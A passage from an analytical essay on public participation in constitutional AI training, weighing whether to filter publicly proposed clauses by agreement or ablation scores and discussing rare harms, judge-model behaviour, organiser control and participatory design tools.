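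The inverse constitution may have made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. All the training prompts came from a collection designed to elicit unsafe behaviour, and none of its ten clauses mentions harm. One clause favours the response that "directly answers the user's specific request", which on such prompts could mean the more dangerous answer. When people rated the 20 clauses one at a time, that clause had the highest average rating.

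## Should a low score keep out a clause the public proposed?

The organisers of a public vote could score the popular clauses before training and leave out those that do badly. Nobody appears to have defended such a filter in print, so the case for it and the replies to objections are put together here from other findings, except where a source is named.

A low score can mean that a clause's votes often contradict human labels, that removing the clause changes no more labels than chance would, or that judge models interpret it differently. The case for filtering depends almost entirely on the last two.

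### The case for a filter

People who vote for a clause expect it to affect the model. Huang and colleagues define alignment with public input as behaviour consistent with what the public wants. A clause that changes nothing cannot contribute to that, yet its supporters will see it in the published constitution and believe they have won something. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) warn of "participation washing", where a deciding body collects citizens' views and then ignores them. A constitution full of inactive clauses would have much the same result, even if nobody intended it.

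Inactive clauses also weaken the legal argument for public constitutions. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a constitution written with the public would make AI systems more legitimate, because citizens would see themselves as its authors. He calls his proposal a thought experiment and assumes that constitutional training does what its developers claim, an assumption that is false for a clause with no effect.

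Clauses with no effect also reduce the influence of the others. If a judge draws one of 75 clauses for each comparison and 25 of them have no effect, each of the other 50 guides 1.3% of the labels instead of 2%. Duplicates cause the opposite problem by giving one idea several shares of the labels. Huang and colleagues merged the similar statements they noticed, but two clauses with different wording can still lead a judge to the same choices. Comparing the judge's choices under each clause would reveal this.

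When a clause is vague, the judge has to decide what it means. Caputo (2026) makes this objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* to bare instructions to be "helpful" or "fair". The voters who approved the public constitution's clause favouring the "most worthwhile" response, for example, did not decide what is worthwhile. But removing the clause wouldn't let them decide either, because the judge would then rely on its default preferences. Vagueness is therefore a reason to rewrite a clause, but only a weak reason to exclude it.

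A filter would also extend the screening that organisers already do. Huang and colleagues removed statements they thought no constitution could make a model follow, and a test would replace some of that guesswork with measurement.

### Whose choices does the score reflect?

*Feedback Forensics* showed that when two responses differed in how much harmful information they contained, Chatbot Arena users usually chose the one with more. A clause from the public that favours less harmful information would score far below chance on those labels, so a filter based on agreement would reject it. Yet its supporters may have proposed it because they dislike what models learn from such choices. Low agreement with existing labels is therefore a poor reason to exclude a clause that is meant to change them.

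A defender of filtering can reply by scoring influence instead of agreement. An ablation would show that this clause changes the judge's choices. This answers the worry about false assurance, which concerns clauses with no effect. The low agreement is still worth reporting, because some supporters may have approved an abstract rule without imagining the answers it would favour, and they might change their minds after reading a few.

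The labels may also come from the wrong people. Abiri argues that a constitution gets its authority from a particular political community, and a crowd of anonymous website users is not such a community. Beltoft and colleagues write about models built for a single country, with Denmark as their example. If Danes had approved a clause, American crowdworkers' choices would be a weak reason to remove it.

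Even if the participants label the pairs themselves, averaging their labels can still override a minority. Caputo criticises the vote run by Huang and colleagues as a form of majority rule, but that isn't quite right, because a statement needed support from both opinion groups, so neither the larger nor the smaller group could get its distinctive demands through. His description fits a filter based on average agreement much better. Under such a filter, a clause about making answers accessible to people with disabilities could fail because most labellers don't need accessible answers and prefer the other answer in the pair.

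When a clause is meant to help a particular group, members of that group could supply the labels. If 50 of 1,000 participants belong to the group, they could produce 200 labels by labelling four pairs each. Organisers would have to decide which clauses to score this way, and participants may disagree about that too.

### Eighteen votes on a rare harm

Bell and colleagues argue that preference data underemphasises dangers that seldom come up in ordinary use. Take an invented clause about recognising signs of a drug overdose, and suppose it is relevant to 1% of conversations. In a set of 1,800 pairs, the number that Kyrychenko and colleagues used, it gets 18 votes. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error with $n$ votes is

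$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

which gives about 23 percentage points either way for 18 votes and about 7 for 200.

The clause needs to match at least 14 of the 18 labels to pass the usual test against chance. If its true accuracy is 70%, it would pass only about a third of the time. With 200 pairs, it would pass almost every time. Finding 200 relevant pairs in ordinary data would take about 20,000 conversations, so somebody has to write the pairs.

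A coverage cutoff would remove this clause however accurate it was, because the clause could cover at most 1% of pairs and the lowest threshold in ICAI+ is 2%.

Ablation on the ordinary data doesn't help much either. Suppose the default judge gets nine of the 18 relevant pairs right, so the clause can correct at most nine. Even with the steadiest rubrics in the study by Roy and colleagues, two identical runs would differ on about 6% of pairs, or 108 of 1,800. If those differences raise or lower agreement at random, their net effect has a standard deviation of about ten labels, more than the clause's largest possible contribution. Looking only at the 18 relevant pairs removes most of this noise, and nine corrections would then be convincing, but a net gain of three or four would still be impossible to tell from luck.

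More data doesn't solve the problem of severity, because agreement counts a missed overdose and a badly formatted list as one error each. If the overdose clause corrects nine labels and a formatting clause corrects 90, the two are worth the same only if a mistake about an overdose is ten times as serious as a mistake about formatting. No dataset can supply that ratio, though most people would probably put it far higher than ten.

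Someone who favours filtering could accept all this and require purpose-built pairs for any clause with low coverage. That is a good reply if the pairs are varied and the organisers also run the default judge on them. If a language model writes ten near-identical versions of each of 20 scenarios, the 200 pairs may contain little more information than 20, and the margin of error could be as wide as 22 points. The default judge is needed because a judge may pick the intended response in written examples regardless of the clause, as Kyrychenko and colleagues' judge usually did.

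### Four reasons for a score of zero

A judge model that already prefers safe answers will give the same labels with or without a clause about safety, so the clause's influence score will be zero. The clause may still be one of the most important in the constitution, and the next judge model may not prefer safe answers without it.

A designer can find out why a clause scores zero. If removing the clause from the full list changes nothing, there are at least four possible reasons, and a set of 100 purpose-built pairs can help to separate them. In this invented example, each number is the count of pairs on which the judge picks the response that the clause favours.

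| Reason for the zero | No constitution | Clause alone | Opposite clause alone | Full list | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge already follows it | 95 | 95 | 15 | 95 | Keep it and retest with each new judge |
| The judge does not respond to it | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | Rewrite it |
| Another clause duplicates it | 55 | 90 | 15 | 90 | Merge the two |
| Another clause outweighs it | 55 | 90 | 15 | 55 | State which has priority |

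A filter that removed every clause that scored zero would remove all four, but only the second gives its supporters false assurance in the simple sense. The first clause's supporters are getting the behaviour they asked for.

The test with an opposite clause can fail if the judge has strong safety training, because such a judge may favor safety whatever its instructions. It would then pick the safer response on about 95 pairs in every column, and the designer could not tell whether it had interpreted the clause correctly. Trying a judge with less safety training would help.

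Keeping an already-followed clause does little harm, because a judge that draws clauses at random uses it for only a small share of labels. A designer who wants a shorter list could move such clauses to a reserve and restore them when a new judge needs them, but while a clause was in reserve, outsiders could not point to it in the constitution if the model's behaviour changed. Beltoft and colleagues would treat commitments grounded in human rights as settled from the start, so their place would not depend on a test of one year's model.

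### Who chooses the dataset and the cutoff?

A clause in favour of less harmful information fails a 50% cutoff on Chatbot Arena but passes it on PRISM, where people usually made the opposite choice. Whoever picks the dataset therefore decides whether the clause is kept, perhaps without realising it. The organisers gain further control by choosing the judge model. Clifford and colleagues found that models often vote differently on the same principle.

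Beltoft and colleagues argue that the designers of any participatory procedure make value-laden choices before the public has authorised them. They trace the problem to political theory, where it applies to every founding, because the authority that would justify the process cannot exist before the process does.

One defence of the filter is that choosing clauses by vote also involves a cutoff. Huang and colleagues had to pick one, and they acknowledge that their choices about selecting, merging and rewording statements could affect how well the result represents the public. They also mention that a cutoff could be avoided by keeping every statement and having the judge draw the popular ones more often. So there is discretion even without a filter, but a filter adds more, through technical decisions that voters are unlikely to notice.

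Organisers can limit this by fixing the dataset, judge and cutoff before they see any scores, and by publishing the excluded clauses with their results. Beltoft and colleagues argue that nobody can audit a constitution for capture by one group if it records only the winning positions. The same applies to a filter if the clauses it excludes are not published.

Openness about the test still does not settle who should run it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that performing well does not give anyone the right to govern. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts. In his view, the board can make Meta's moderation of speech more acceptable, but it cannot justify Meta having that power at all. The same criticism would apply to a company that filters the public's clauses, even if its method is careful and transparent.

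A simulation by Beltoft and colleagues shows how much depends on trusting the organisers. A thousand simulated citizens proposed clauses, and a committee of 50 decided which to adopt. When developers held half the seats and randomly chosen citizens held the rest, at least 90% of the adopted clauses were harmless in at least 95% of runs, as long as no more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful ones. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, nearly all the adopted clauses were harmless even when every citizen was trying to insert harmful ones.

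But the simulation assumes that developers never act in bad faith, so it can't test what happens if they use their position to keep out clauses they dislike. The researchers note that giving developers more seats reduces citizens' real power. Even with no attackers, about 23% of harmless proposals failed to get in, which the researchers attribute mainly to the committee's limited capacity for review. Carefully reviewing every low-scoring clause could create a similar backlog.

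### Five uses of a score

The objections are much more damaging to some uses of a score than to others.

| Use of the score | Objections it meets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exclusion | None | Loses good clauses for any of the reasons above |
| Trigger for rewriting | Partly rare harms and already-followed clauses, since no clause is lost | The new text may differ from what people approved |
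| Report to proposers before the vote | Existing labels and unrepresentative labellers; partly control by organisers | A second round of participation |
| Purpose-built pairs labelled by participants | Existing labels, unrepresentative labellers and rare harms; already-followed clauses if the default judge is tested too | Thousands of pairs to write and label |
| Check after adoption | Already-followed clauses; partly rare harms | Problems come to light only after training or release |

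Automatic exclusion is by far the easiest option to run because it needs only judge calls and a threshold. It is defensible for exact duplicates, since the remaining copy contains the same idea.

Rewriting suits clauses that the judge misunderstands. ICAI+ also rewrites principles, but it counts any disagreement with the human label as a failure, so applying it to a public clause could gradually turn a demand for change into a description of existing preferences. Rewrites of a public clause should instead be based on cases where the judge's choice differs from what the clause's supporters meant, and only the supporters can identify those cases. For example, a researcher who adds an exception for fiction to the public constitution's "least scary" clause has decided for its supporters what they meant.

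Reporting the score to the people who proposed the clause avoids this. Abiri's earlier article describes a process in which the public contributes ideas, a smaller group drafts the text in private, and the public then debates and ratifies it. The scores could be published with the draft. Abiri's process lets experts edit and even discard proposals as long as the public makes the final decision, so a score can inform the vote but should not overrule it.

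His later article cites research on procedural justice, which finds that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. A score of 51.3% is not such a reason. A useful report would show a few pairs on which the clause changed the label, a few on which it should have but didn't, and how the judge chose without it. If a clause still has no effect after its supporters have seen this and tried other wordings, voters could reasonably leave it out, or keep it with a note that training does not yet implement it.

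Where participants reject a clause for different reasons of principle, a yes-or-no vote may be too crude. Beltoft and colleagues propose marking such clauses as contested and recording a minority version alongside the main one. A clause qualifies only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group, and concerns values rather than facts. A clause that scores low because two groups of participants want different answers might therefore qualify, unlike one that scores low because judges misread it.

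Purpose-built pairs address the most objections. With 200 pairs for each of 75 clauses, organisers would need 15,000 pairs. If a sample the size of Huang and colleagues' labelled each pair once, each person would label about 15 pairs, compared with the 38 or so votes each person cast in their study. Reading two responses takes longer than voting on a sentence, but the task is still feasible. Deciding who writes the pairs is harder, because the writer can make a clause look good or bad.

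Caputo proposes a similar process, in which a language model would generate sample cases from the principles that participants choose, and the participants would decide how each principle applies. Cases that involve several principles would go to supporters of different ones. If they choose the same outcome, the case becomes a fixed point for the model, even if they never agree on the reason. These cases would also provide examples of how to resolve conflicts between clauses, which Huang and colleagues left to the model. Caputo presents the design as promising but still in need of experiments.

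Two recent projects have tried parts of this idea. Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) built *Botender*, a tool that lets members of an online community propose changes to their chatbot's instructions. The tool generates cases showing how the bot would behave, chosen to expose disagreements between members or gaps between what people wanted and what the instructions produce. The members revise the instructions and decide together when to adopt them. In a validation study, participants found these cases more useful than standard test cases for spotting possible improvements and differences of opinion. Six communities on the chat platform Discord then used the tool for five days.

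Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, worked with experts instead of the general public. They first observed 19 workshops, run in partnership with OpenAI, in which nine mental health specialists drafted rules for a model and repeatedly looked for quick ways to test them. They then built a tool that lets a group write rules together while each member privately tests a model that follows the current draft. Eight groups, with 22 experts in mental health and law, produced more novel rules with this tool than with a baseline tool. Some of the novel rules specified when the model should refer a user to a human expert.

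In both projects, people judged a rule by what it did in particular cases, and the decision remained theirs. But their rules were instructions in a model's prompt, so a change takes effect immediately. A clause used for training affects the model only through thousands of labels, so one that works well in a prompt may not work well after training.

A check after adoption covers what earlier tests miss. Abiri suggests independent audits and a special court where people could bring cases against an AI system that had violated the constitution. Developers cannot retrain a released model after every judgment, so the court's rulings would form a public collection of examples for training later models. Rare harms would eventually reach the court, but only after someone had suffered one. An audit can also show that a model breaks a rule without showing whether the clause, the AI judge or the training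 was at fault, so the organisers would still need the earlier label tests to know what to fix.
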